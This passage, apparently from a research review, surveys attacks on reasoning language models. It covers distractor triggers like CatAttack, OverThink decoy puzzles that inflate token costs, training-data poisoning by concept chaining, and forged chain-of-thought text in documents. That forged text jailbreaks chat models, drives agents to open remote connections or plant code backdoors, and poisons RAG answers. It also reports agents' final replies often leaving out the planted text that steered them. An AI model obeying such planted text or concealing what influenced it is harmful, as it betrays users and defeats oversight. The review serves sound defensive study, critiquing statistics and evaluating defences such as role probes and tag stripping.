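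Because the search makes many attempts per question, it can also succeed by chance. A model that made a random mistake on 2% of attempts would fail at least once in 20 attempts on 33% of questions (1 − 0.98²⁰). That is close to the 35% success rate on V3, so some of the 574 additions may have had no effect of their own. A control with 20 harmless additions per question would test this, but Rajeev and colleagues don't describe one.

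### Does the error rate triple?

The researchers picked three triggers that don't depend on the question: the advice about saving, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. The last one suggests a false answer before the model starts reasoning, as MPA does, although more tentatively, so it isn't really irrelevant.

They added each trigger to 225 new problems and compared the error rates with those on the plain problems. The table shows the error-rate multipliers for R1 and for a smaller model trained on R1's output, assuming the triggers keep the order in which the paper introduces them.

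| Model | Saving advice | Cat remark | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The threefold rise on R1 is from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 of the 225 problems to about 10. The higher figure includes every problem where any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail on each. Rajeev and colleagues don't say that they gave it three chances on the plain problems. They describe the baseline only as the rate of random errors over ten runs per question.

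Having three tries could by itself account for most of the rise. If R1 fails on 1.5% of tries and each try is independent, it will fail at least once in three tries on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model, with a baseline of about 2.8%, gives 8.2%, and the reported rate is 8.0%. Real errors are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same difficult problems. Three tries without triggers would therefore produce somewhat lower rates than these, so the triggers may still have some effect. The results for single triggers don't have this problem, and they show at most a doubling.

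If the triggers are in the assumed order, the cat remark that gave the attack its name had no measurable effect on R1's accuracy. The abstract nevertheless says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, and The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that phrases like it triple error rates.

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) separately tested the cat remark on two small reasoning models and found no consistent loss of accuracy. On 50 questions from each of two maths datasets, accuracy rose or fell by at most 2 percentage points. The models' reasoning became 16% to 45% longer, although in one of the four comparisons ten random tokens lengthened it just as much.

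The suggested answer had a clearer effect in at least one case. R1 had correctly solved a geometry problem in 2,346 tokens, with the answer 61. With the suggestion of 175 added, it used 16,420 tokens. It applied a theorem to the wrong pair of line segments and got contradictory results. Its working shows that it then settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it.

Rajeev and colleagues also found that the triggers at least doubled the length of the response in 16.2% of cases on R1, 9.9% on OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% on o3-mini. They give no comparable figure for repeated runs of the question without a trigger, where response length also varies.

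Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025 and presented it at COLM, a conference on language models. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, the new version tested ordinary chat models such as Mistral and Phi-4 as well as reasoning models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors. Training them on examples of the attack also helped some models, but didn't protect them against triggers missing from the training examples.

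The larger sample is an improvement, but the headline figure is still a multiplier. A rise of 700% could mean that the error rate went from 1% to 8% or from 0.1% to 0.8%. Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, the code for the attack, defines success as the multiplicative increase in the error rate, so a few extra mistakes can produce a high score for a model that rarely fails.

### Typing errors and swapped words

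An attacker can also misspell words in a question without changing its content. A person who reads that the library "shares teh rest equally" will barely pause, and the answer is still 42. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for typing errors that make a model fail. According to Si and colleagues, the search favours errors that make the model more likely to reply that it cannot answer the question, so the attacker has a fixed target and does not need to choose a false answer.

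Gan and colleagues then collected altered questions that had been tested on other models into a benchmark called R²ATA, which anyone can run on a model too large or too closed to attack directly. It covers GSM8K and two broader sets of questions on logic, common sense and general knowledge. Many of the harmful edits were extra spaces between words. The researchers suggest that models handle repeated spaces badly because they are rare in training data. If so, a program that removes repeated spaces and corrects spelling before the model reads the question would be a simple defence, although it would have to leave names, formulas and code unchanged.

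*MSCR* replaces a single word in the input with a correctly spelled word of similar meaning. It draws candidates from a dictionary of related words, from words that the target model represents similarly, and from another model's guesses about which words fit the context. This reduced accuracy by up to 49.89% on GSM8K and 35.40% on MATH-500, and made the models' responses longer.

These falls are far larger than CatAttack's, but they are meaningful only if the altered questions kept their original answers. A replacement word can fit the sentence and still change the arithmetic. If "keeps 24 bookmarks" becomes "finds 24 bookmarks", the library has 384 to share and each school gets 48. *MSCR* filters its candidates and reports that the questions stay close in meaning. But CatAttack had a similar automatic check, and people still rejected two-fifths of its apparent successes on R1. An attack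 that tries many replacements for every word also gives the model many chances to fail at random.

### Distractors that resemble the problem

Researchers studied irrelevant information before they treated it as an attack. In 2023, Shi, Chen and colleagues used GSM-IC, a modified version of GSM8K, to show that irrelevant sentences can seriously reduce a model's accuracy on school maths problems. Later benchmarks, including GSM-Symbolic in 2024, tested distractors and other controlled changes more systematically (Ye, Chavan and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining*). Nobody had optimised the early distractors against a particular model, so similar errors could happen by accident, for example when someone pastes in a long email with one relevant paragraph.

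The problem persists in small reasoning models. *DAGGER* (2026) tested distractors on maths problems in Bengali. With few-shot prompting, distractors reduced the score of a chat model with 3 billion parameters from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models did better, but still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points and used about 5.2 times as many tokens as the chat models. This extra token use makes them more attractive to an attacker who wants to increase a user's bill.

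The most harmful distractors gave quantities for someone or something related to the subject of the problem, such as the museum's 32 bookmarks. Error rates with these ranged from 46% to 94%. Unlike a remark about cats, they supply a number that could plausibly enter the calculation. They are also the easiest to get wrong when writing a test, because one poorly chosen verb can make them relevant. DAGGER's figures come from small models working in a language with relatively little training data, so the danger is probably smaller for a large model working in English.

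### Ordinary paragraphs that favour one answer

Most distractors cause some wrong answer, but not one the attacker has chosen. Concept chaining is a less conspicuous way to steer a model towards a particular answer. Ye and colleagues write a short paragraph that connects the subject of a multiple-choice question to the chosen option through one or two intermediate ideas, without stating that the option is correct. For a question about the meaning of "Dalai Lama", the paragraph can link the term to the option "Lover of Wisdom" through the idea of a philosopher.

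Concept chaining puts its text in the model's training data, while the other attacks described here put theirs in the prompt. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the paragraphs and then asked it the original questions. They mention retrieved documents as another possible route but didn't test it. They used only questions on which the model already wavered, giving a second-choice answer at least 3 times in 11 attempts.

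They used reinforcement learning to train another model to write better paragraphs. The reward was higher when a paragraph made the chosen answer more likely, and lower when a judge model could identify which answer the paragraph favoured. The table compares these paragraphs with other kinds of training text. Human readers assessed 50 examples of three of the four kinds.

| Training text | Model chose the target answer | Judge model identified the target | People identified the target |
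|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the question | 39.7% | 75.9% | 86% |
| Similar question | 25.3% | 38.1% | 16% |
| Similar question, same reward | 28.3% | 22.5% | Not reported |
| Connecting paragraph, same reward | 30.0% | 15.1% | 4% |

The paragraphs are much harder to recognise than paraphrases, but their effect is small. They steered the model only 4.7 percentage points more often than ordinary similar questions did, and 1.7 points more often than similar questions written for the same reward. Readers identified the target only 4% of the time, which is surprisingly low because the questions had two to five options, so guessing would have identified it more often. Either the readers could decline to choose, or many paragraphs seemed to support a different option. The reward would encourage such paragraphs, since it penalises the writer only when the judge picks the target.

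### Decoy problems in retrieved text

*OverThink* runs up costs by placing a hard puzzle, called a decoy, in a web page, document or code repository that an application will retrieve. The model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question correctly. With x′ as the altered outside text, the attacker's problem is:

> choose x′ to maximise the average length of R′, subject to a′ ≈ a

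The answer must also contain no sign of the puzzle. OverThink is both an indirect prompt injection and a reasoning attack.

A model can use more reasoning tokens on a problem that people find easier. On average across o1, o1-mini and R1, a Sudoku puzzle took 21,080 reasoning tokens, a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923, and a question about quantum physics took 1,464. The researchers think that the best decoys have many small steps that a model can check, because each failed check makes the model try again. For their decoys, they mostly used Markov decision processes, in which a solver has to find the best choices in a table of states, probabilities and rewards.

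The attacker gives a second language model a few such puzzles, has it write new variants, and measures how many reasoning tokens the target uses on each one. This number varies between runs of the same puzzle, so the attacker averages several runs. The best variants become examples for the next round. An attacker without access to the target can run the same process on another model.

The attacker also has to give the model a reason to solve the decoy puzzle. When the researchers just told a model to solve a puzzle and not mention it, the model tended to ignore the puzzle. The planted text therefore makes the puzzle seem necessary to the task and gives its solution a trivial effect on the reply, such as determining a single word. One version of the text works with any document. Another ties the puzzle to the subject of a particular page, which takes more effort but makes the text harder to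 remove.

In one example, a user asks in what year a human first landed on Mars. Given an article without a decoy, the model used 384 tokens and replied that nobody has. With the general decoy added, it used 10,624 tokens, 27.7 times as many, and still gave the right answer. The average increase in tokens was 13-fold on FreshQA and 46-fold on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions, and up to 12-fold on MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. Coding agents used up to 17 times as many tokens when the decoy was in a code file, a README file or a file of instructions for the agent. Images with irrelevant visual details increased token use at most 2.7-fold.

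A high multiplier can come from an easy question as well as a strong attack. Suppose a decoy adds 10,000 tokens to every request. A question that normally takes 200 tokens now takes 51 times as many, while one that normally takes 1,000 takes only 11 times as many. The attacker has added the same amount to the bill in both cases. An operator should look at the number of extra tokens per request, not just the multiplier.

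### Ten tokens that prolong the reasoning

Si and colleagues make a model reason for longer without a decoy puzzle, by adjusting ten tokens added to the end of a question. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. They used two small open models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen.

The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses, L = αL₁ + βL₂ + γL₃. The first falls as the model becomes more likely to write a long response prepared in advance. It counts only the 1% of that response's tokens that depend most on the question, because the model would write most of the others anyway. The second falls as words that often begin a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", become more likely. The third falls as the model becomes less likely to end its reasoning or its reply. At each of 1,000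 steps, the search uses gradients to find token replacements that should reduce the total.

The table shows averages for 50 GSM8K questions when each model always chose its most likely next token.

| | Llama-based, plain | Llama-based, attacked | Qwen-based, plain | Qwen-based, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 574 | 1,914 | 169 | 1,531 |
| Answer tokens | 266 | 160 | 310 | 193 |
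| All output tokens | 839 | 2,074 | 479 | 1,724 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 92% | 82% | 88% |

The researchers describe a three- to nine-fold increase in reasoning, but customers pay for the whole output, which grew only 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold because the visible answers became shorter. Ten random tokens didn't lengthen the reasoning on these questions, so the search produced the effect. On the Llama-based model, the first loss alone brought the reasoning to 1,100 tokens, and adding the other two raised it to 1,914.

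Accuracy rose, probably because these small models benefited from the extra reasoning. An operator who watched only accuracy might think the service had improved.

The additions transferred unevenly to other models. Additions made on the Qwen-based model increased the output of o1-mini and o3-mini about 2.5-fold, but R1's by only about a fifth. Those made on the Llama-based model shortened the output of R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model. Si and colleagues suggest that an addition transfers best between models that divide text into tokens the same way, as they say Qwen, R1 and QwQ do. That suggestion doesn't explain why the largest relative increases were on OpenAI's models, which divide text differently.

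The attack is also less practical than a universal trigger. The attacker has to know each question in advance and run a separate search for it, whereas one decoy on a popular page can affect every question for which a system retrieves that page.

### Who pays, and what would limit the cost

When an application is free or has a fixed monthly fee, the company that runs it pays for the extra tokens. A developer who runs a coding agent on a metered account pays for them directly. *OverThink* lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens. At that rate, the 10,240 extra tokens in the Mars example would cost $2.76. At GPT-3.5's 2023 price of $1.50 per million, they would have cost less than two cents.

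Decoy problems also cause delays. Other customers may have to wait while a shared machine works through the decoys, and a slow response can matter more than the bill when a model controls a robot. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that puts text in a robot's surroundings, where its vision model will read it. The text had to make the task seem to need more reasoning, because arbitrary text didn't reliably slow the model down. The strongest examples combined several demands, such as a calculation and an ethical conflict.

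These attacks are hard to notice because the model still answers correctly, as it does with the trained-in triggers of BadThink and BadReasoner. Users see nothing wrong with the answer, and tests with an answer key show no loss of accuracy. The operator can see the number of tokens, but hard questions also use many, so one high count is weak evidence of an attack.

Filtering retrieved text can catch the general version of the decoy because its standard wording is recognisable. In the version written for a particular page, the puzzle is part of the information the user needs, so a filter that deletes the puzzle may also delete the answer. Paraphrasing the page before the model reads it should break Si and colleagues' additions, which depend on exact tokens, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the decoy puzzle. *OverThink* concludes that existing defences are largely ineffective or make the model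 worse at its task.

A monitor that reads the reasoning has more evidence of an attack. *Beyond Content Safety* examined 4,155 chains of thought and found that slowdown attacks mostly produced repeated loops and departures from the user's goal. Solving a Markov decision process when the user asked about Mars, for example, is a clear departure. The attack on robots suggests that a monitor might not need the full reasoning, because signs of a long response appeared within the first 32 output tokens. The attackers used those signs to rank their candidates with little compute, and a defender could use them to stop a response early.

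A token limit caps spending, but a model that reaches it while still working on the decoy may return an incomplete answer or none, and the customer still pays for the tokens. A strict limit also stops the model from finishing legitimate hard problems. An operator could instead set the limit by task, with a few thousand tokens for a factual question and far more for a programming job. If a request reaches its limit, the operator could retry it without the retrieved page.

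## Forged reasoning in documents and tool outputs

Forged reasoning is outside text written to look like a model's own chain of thought. Like a decoy puzzle, it can be placed on a web page, but it resembles work the model has already finished instead of giving it extra work. In the bookmark problem, where each school should get 42, the worksheet's author could add a paragraph in the clipped style of a model's notes, as if the model had already done the sums and confirmed 37. The paragraph gives no instruction, but if the model treats it as its own finished work, it may not do the sums itself.

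Jailbreaks, prompt injections and reasoning attacks can all use forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues used it for the first two, and *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to make models answer factual questions wrongly.

### How a model tells its own reasoning from other text

Ye and colleagues attribute these attacks to role confusion, in which a model infers who wrote a passage largely from how it reads, and then gives it the authority of that apparent source. To test this, they needed to measure how a model represents the source of each token, separately from what the text says. Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training a classifier to do this, because questions nearly always appear under the user tag and reasoning under the reasoning tag. The classifier might learn to recognise questions instead of tags.

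They therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The wording was identical each time, so any difference in the model's internal values had to come from the tag. They then trained linear classifiers, which they call role probes, to estimate from those values which tag a token is under. If h_t stands for the internal values at token t, its "CoTness" is

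> CoTness(t) = P(reasoning tag | h_t)

Userness and Toolness are the matching probabilities for the user and tool tags.

The researchers applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the model's answers 5%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness.

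The probes had learned only the effect of tags, so the last two results mean that the style of the reasoning shifts the internal values in the same direction as a real reasoning tag, and by enough to outweigh a real user tag. This is probably because style and tag almost always agree in training, so a model can rely on style there without making mistakes.

Four open-weight models showed the same pattern for user messages. When the researchers put real users' messages under the tool tag, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. The evidence for reasoning is narrower. In an extended write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues say that few models represent the reasoning role as distinctly as gpt-oss-20b does, so the tomato conversation was a favourable case.

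Along with style, explicit claims and position affect which role a model assigns to text. Plainly stating that a command comes from the user raises the command's Userness. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input registered as nearly 100% system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens later registered at about 5%.

Models can retain information about where text came from, even if that information doesn't affect which text they treat as trustworthy. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes probes trained on text in which role and format varied independently. The researchers then reversed the pairing of role and format for the test, so a probe that relied on format would fail. The probes still identified the true role, scoring 0.924 on a Qwen model and 0.918 on a Llama model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier that saw only the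 formatting scored 0.508. Ye and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal values.

### Style counts for more than the argument

In chat experiments, Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models from 2025 on 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to over 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models. The attack also worked without modification on GLM-4.6 (92%), MiniMax-M2 (74%) and Kimi K2 (84%).

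Two further experiments changed the argument and the style separately. In one, the researchers replaced the forged justification with an absurd one, such as that the request was acceptable because the user had a lucky coin. The attack's success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible justifications, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. In the other, a second model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its justification, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

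Smaller edits had smaller effects. Replacing one two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 42%, and turning its clipped sentences into normal ones lowered it to 26%. Changing the pronouns made little difference. The paper attributes these results to gpt-oss-20b alone, but the attack succeeded against that model more than 80% of the time in the main test, and 61% seems to be the average for all six models. The ranking of the edits is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

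The probes help explain the result. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, probably because a forgery contains more of the phrases and sentence patterns typical of reasoning. The rewritten forgeries averaged 29%.

CoTness also predicted which attacks would succeed, before the model had written anything. When the researchers grouped 626 attempts by the CoTness of the forged text, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. But half of these attempts used the rewritten forgeries, which had low CoTness and usually failed, so this comparison partly repeats the previous experiment.

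An experiment with agents gives better evidence that Userness predicts whether an attack succeeds. The researchers hid the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in web pages and varied only the surrounding text, using 212 versions. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. In a logistic regression that controlled for the source the surrounding text claimed, the coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The probe therefore detected differences between texts that claimed the same source.

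### Agents that read a forged page

Forged reasoning also led agents to obey a hidden upload command in most attempts, even though the user had warned them about malicious commands in the page. Without the forged reasoning, they usually ignored the command. The forged reasoning averaged 84% CoTness and the command 51% Userness, although both were under the tool tag. Ye and colleagues argue that the attack works only if the agent mistakes the command for the user's request and the forged reasoning for its own decision to carry it out.

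Newer open-weight models remain vulnerable, though to very different degrees. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) ran 6,000 direct trials on three models and 1,200 agent trials on two others.

In the direct trials, the system prompt contained 150 invented customer records and a rule against sharing them. The user was the attacker and added a short forged thought before asking for the data. The researchers wrote 100 such thoughts and ran each one ten times per model, both with and without typed tags that imitate the markers around a model's reasoning. A trial counted as a success if any complete item of customer data appeared in the model's reply or reasoning.

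| Model | Without typed tags | With typed tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

When a request for the data came without a forged thought, the models always refused it, so the forgeries had an effect, but a modest one. The forged thoughts were short and didn't imitate any particular model.

For the agent trials, the researchers did imitate particular models. An agent in an isolated test network had to summarise a business document that contained planted text. In one task, the text was meant to make the agent open a remote connection through which the attacker could read secrets. In the other, it was meant to make the agent add a backdoor to a software project and upload the changed code. Here, a backdoor is hidden access in ordinary software, not a trigger in a model. The researchers wrote the planted text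 in the target's own reasoning style, in the other model's style, or as ordinary instructions. They read every transcript and counted only completed attacks. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 runs. The rate with typed tags is listed first and the rate without them second.

| Target | Style of the planted text | Remote connection | Software backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 42% / 8% | 50% / 10% |
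| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20% / 6% | 14% / 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2's reasoning | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Both | Ordinary instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Text in GLM's style sometimes transferred to MiniMax, but text in MiniMax's style succeeded only once in 200 runs on GLM. The 50% rate is based on 25 successes in 50 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

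The ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs. They were presented as a security exercise, with only one version for each task, so the result doesn't show that every injection without forged reasoning would fail. Text that imitates a user, for example, can be very effective. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, planted fake user messages in tool outputs, with imitations of the markers that separate real messages. When the planted tasks were everyday ones, such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). Their test let the attacker insert any characters, which some real tools would prevent.

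### What the agent trials cannot separate

Illendula and colleagues got the text in each model's style by openly asking the model to carry out the malicious task and copying its reasoning. They acknowledge that this creates a confound, because the copied text contains the target's own plan for the task as well as its style. MiniMax may have obeyed because the text sounded like its reasoning, or because the plan suited the way it works. The lopsided transfer has the same two explanations, since GLM may have written a plan that was easier for another model to follow.

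A test with the missing control would keep the plan and change only the style. Ye and colleagues rewrote their forgeries in a different style, and the attacks succeeded far less often. But they tested chat requests, which need no plan, so their result makes the style explanation more likely for agents without settling it.

The confound doesn't affect the comparison between tagged and untagged text, because the wording was the same in both. Typed tags raised attack success about fivefold on MiniMax. This need not conflict with the finding that gpt-oss-20b largely ignores tags, because that experiment tested real tags rather than imitations, which an attacker can type as an additional cue.

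Style is only part of the explanation, and how large a part depends on the model. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether passages had come from a tool. Some passages had misleading content but no imitation markers, while others had imitation markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the passages with misleading content but often wrong about those with imitation markers. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about the passages with misleading content.

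### What the user sees afterwards

Illendula and colleagues also recorded whether the agent's final reply mentioned the planted text. The table shows how often the reply did not mention it, again with typed tags first.

| Target | Style of the planted text | Remote connection | Software backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 71% / 65% | 68% / 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM-5.2's reasoning | 80% / 91% | 77% / 84% |
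| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2's reasoning | 100% / 98% | 90% / 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 92% / 22% | 86% / 42% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Ordinary instructions | 2% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary instructions | 18% / 0% | 4% / 6% |

These figures include failed attacks. In the remote-connection task, GLM never mentioned the tagged text written in its own style, but it carried out the attack in only 16% of those runs. In the rest, it summarised the document without mentioning the strange passage. MiniMax mentioned the text in about 30% of the runs in the two most successful conditions, more often than GLM did in conditions where the attack nearly always failed, so the table doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that the most successful attacks were also the least visible.

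Asking the model afterwards may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted reasoning that made models leave an item out of a list, then asked the models why it was missing. Across 30,000 replies, the models rarely disclosed the influence, according to Illendula and colleagues.

### One misleading document, one wrong answer

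*AdversarialCoT*, by Song and colleagues, applies the idea to factual questions. It attacks retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives a model the best matches along with the question. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) had already proposed planting documents that imitate a model's reasoning. *AdversarialCoT* limits the attacker to one document per question and uses feedback from the target to improve that document.

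Let C be the collection, S(q, C) the documents that the search returns for question q, and M the model. The attacker picks a false answer y* and writes a document d so that

> M(q, S(q, C ∪ {d})) = y*

The document has to be retrieved before it can mislead the model, so the overall success rate is the share of documents retrieved multiplied by the share of those that produce the false answer.

The attacker first observes how the target model reasons about a few questions. Reasoning models often state what they will examine, go through the evidence, and then combine it to reach an answer. A second model writes a document that follows the same steps but ends at the false answer. If the search doesn't return the document or the target rejects its argument, the second model revises it, up to three times.

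Song and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets. The questions in MS MARCO come from web searches, those in NQ can be answered from Wikipedia, and those in HotpotQA require combining facts from several articles. The system gave the model five documents per question.

| Target | Dataset | Retrieved | Misled when retrieved | Overall | Overall, no revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
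| Qwen3 | MS MARCO | 91% | 78.0% | 71% | 40% |
| Qwen3 | NQ | 95% | 77.9% | 74% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | HotpotQA | 97% | 82.5% | 80% | 47% |
| GLM-4.5 | MS MARCO | 92% | 56.5% | 59% | 29% |
| GLM-4.5 | NQ | 97% | 53.6% | 52% | 21% |
| GLM-4.5 | HotpotQA | 96% | 74.0% | 71% | 39% |

The 59% for GLM-4.5 on MS MARCO doesn't match the other figures in its row, since 92% of 56.5% is 52%. The other rows are consistent.

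Revisions improved both retrieval and persuasion, with smaller gains in each round. They also required more computation, because every round adds to the text that the second model has to process. An attacker who wanted to change the answers to 100 questions would need 100 documents and up to 300 rounds of revision. Song and colleagues consider the work manageable for a few valuable questions. On the open web, each round could also take days, because a search engine has to index the new version first.

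The AdversarialCoT paper compares its attack with older ones on a small Qwen chat model and a version of that model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but the comparison favours AdversarialCoT more than it should. A document with a direct command to ignore everything else succeeded 65% of the time on the chat model but only 32% on the reasoning version. PoisonedRAG, which plants false information without imitating reasoning, scored 58% and 51%. AdversarialCoT scored 72% and 74%, but it was the only method allowed to make revisions. Without them it scored 53% and 56%, which is worse than PoisonedRAG on the chat model and only slightly better on the reasoning model.

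Some evidence suggests that imitating reasoning matters by itself. When the search found them, the unrevised documents led the reasoning model to give the false answer in 75.7% of cases, compared with 51.5% for PoisonedRAG's documents. But the search found fewer of them than of PoisonedRAG's, so the two figures cover different sets of questions. The study also didn't test documents that keep the argument but drop the reasoning style, and it didn't use role probes. The model may have treated the document as its own thinking, or a well-argued page may just have been more persuasive than a bare claim.

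Documents developed against one model usually worked less well on others, but still had some effect. Song and colleagues conclude that each model has its own weaknesses, which fits the uneven transfer in the agent trials. Their attacker also sees the target's reasoning after each attempt. If a product hid that reasoning, the attacker would know that a document had failed but not which part of the argument the model had rejected.

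### An injection by channel and a reasoning attack by goal

Like an indirect prompt injection, AdversarialCoT reaches the model through outside text, but the attacker's goal is a wrong answer to a legitimate question. In the notation used for the other attacks, the attacker chooses x′ to maximise P(a′ = y* | s, u, x′), where a* is still the correct answer and y* ≠ a*. The system searches, reads and answers, and does nothing that the user didn't ask for.

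The document need not contain a command, so whether it counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Under Willison's definition, it does if joining trusted and untrusted text is enough. The agent trials also use forged reasoning, but their goal is an unauthorised action, so they are injections by both channel and goal. In the chat experiments, the same technique is a jailbreak because the user asks for forbidden content.

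Two other attacks use longer-lasting or more widely distributed forgeries. *FORGE* (2026) targets research agents that read many sources and write a report. One attacker writes all the planted documents, each containing reasoning that leads from an uncontroversial premise to one step of a larger false claim. Together, the documents look like independent sources with compatible conclusions.

The attack in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) adds false entries to an agent's store of past reasoning. An entry might record that the agent has already done a required check. When the agent reads the entry during a later task, it may skip the check without being instructed to. The attacker also labels the entries as verified and written by the agent, so labels that record a memory's source are useful only if an attacker can't write them.

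### Removing tags and screening for style

The simplest defence is to delete typed reasoning tags from documents before the model reads them. On MiniMax, the same text succeeded in 42% and 50% of runs with tags, but in 8% and 10% without them. Illendula and colleagues fairly call tag removal unreliable, but it is still worth doing because it takes little effort and reduced success on MiniMax by about four-fifths. Tag removal had no clear benefit for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in the direct trials, and it would not stop a forgery that relies on style alone.

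The researchers also warn that removing tags can move leaks from the visible reply into the reasoning. Their figures support this for Qwen3.8-27B but not for GLM-5.3-Flash. Without tags, trials in which customer data appeared only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 on Qwen but fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM. Across all the direct trials, about a fifth of the leaks appeared only in the reasoning, so a filter for private data needs to check the reasoning too.

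Illendula and colleagues recommend, but didn't build, a classifier that flags documents written like the deployed model's reasoning. It would have to distinguish forgeries from the many legitimate pages that contain similar text, including tutorials with worked solutions and published transcripts of model output. An attacker could also adjust a forgery until the classifier missed it, as long as enough of the style remained to affect the model.

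Rewriting each document in neutral prose might work better than classifying it, since rewriting cut the success rate of forged reasoning from 61% to 10% in chat requests. However, rewriting could damage code, quotations and legal wording. It would also offer little protection against AdversarialCoT if the false argument itself persuades the model, because a faithful rewrite would preserve that argument.

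Developers can also train models to resist forged reasoning. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly withstand their attack, apparently because the models learned to distrust text that reads like reasoning but doesn't sound like their own. Ye and colleagues consider this a poor solution because a model that can't identify its reasoning by source has to doubt its genuine reasoning too. Its written reasoning then becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do.

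Training against one cue may also fail to protect against another. Edelman and colleagues started with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that was completely vulnerable to both misleading content and imitation markers. After training against misleading content, it resisted new examples of that kind but still failed on imitations of its own message format. Training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content.

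### Reading the model's internal values

The application assembles the input, so the true source of every passage is always available to compare with the source that a role probe infers. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to recognise tool output and flagged any part of a tool's reply that the model represented as something else. The probes separated clean conversations from successful attacks almost perfectly and outperformed classifiers trained on examples of injections. They worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens, probably because random text has no style to learn from.

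They also asked the models directly who had sent each passage. The answers were accurate unless the planted text included an instruction to lie about its source. With that instruction, this method missed nearly every attack on one model and three-quarters on another. The probes still detected those attacks.

Their tests covered text that imitates a user. A probe that looks for anything other than tool output should in principle also flag forged reasoning, but that needs testing. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports weaker results, with scores between 0.631 and 0.822 for probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues, in an exploratory test on a Qwen and a Gemma model. That test measured how strongly planted text in user messages resembled a system prompt, so it isn't a direct replication. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that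 an attacker who knows about a probe can optimise text to make the model's internal values look harmless.

Only someone who runs the model can probe its internal values, so customers of a hosted model depend on the supplier to do it. A probe also can't detect an attack that doesn't confuse the model about a text's source, such as a planted document that the model correctly treats as a web page but still believes.

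### Auditing tool calls and answers

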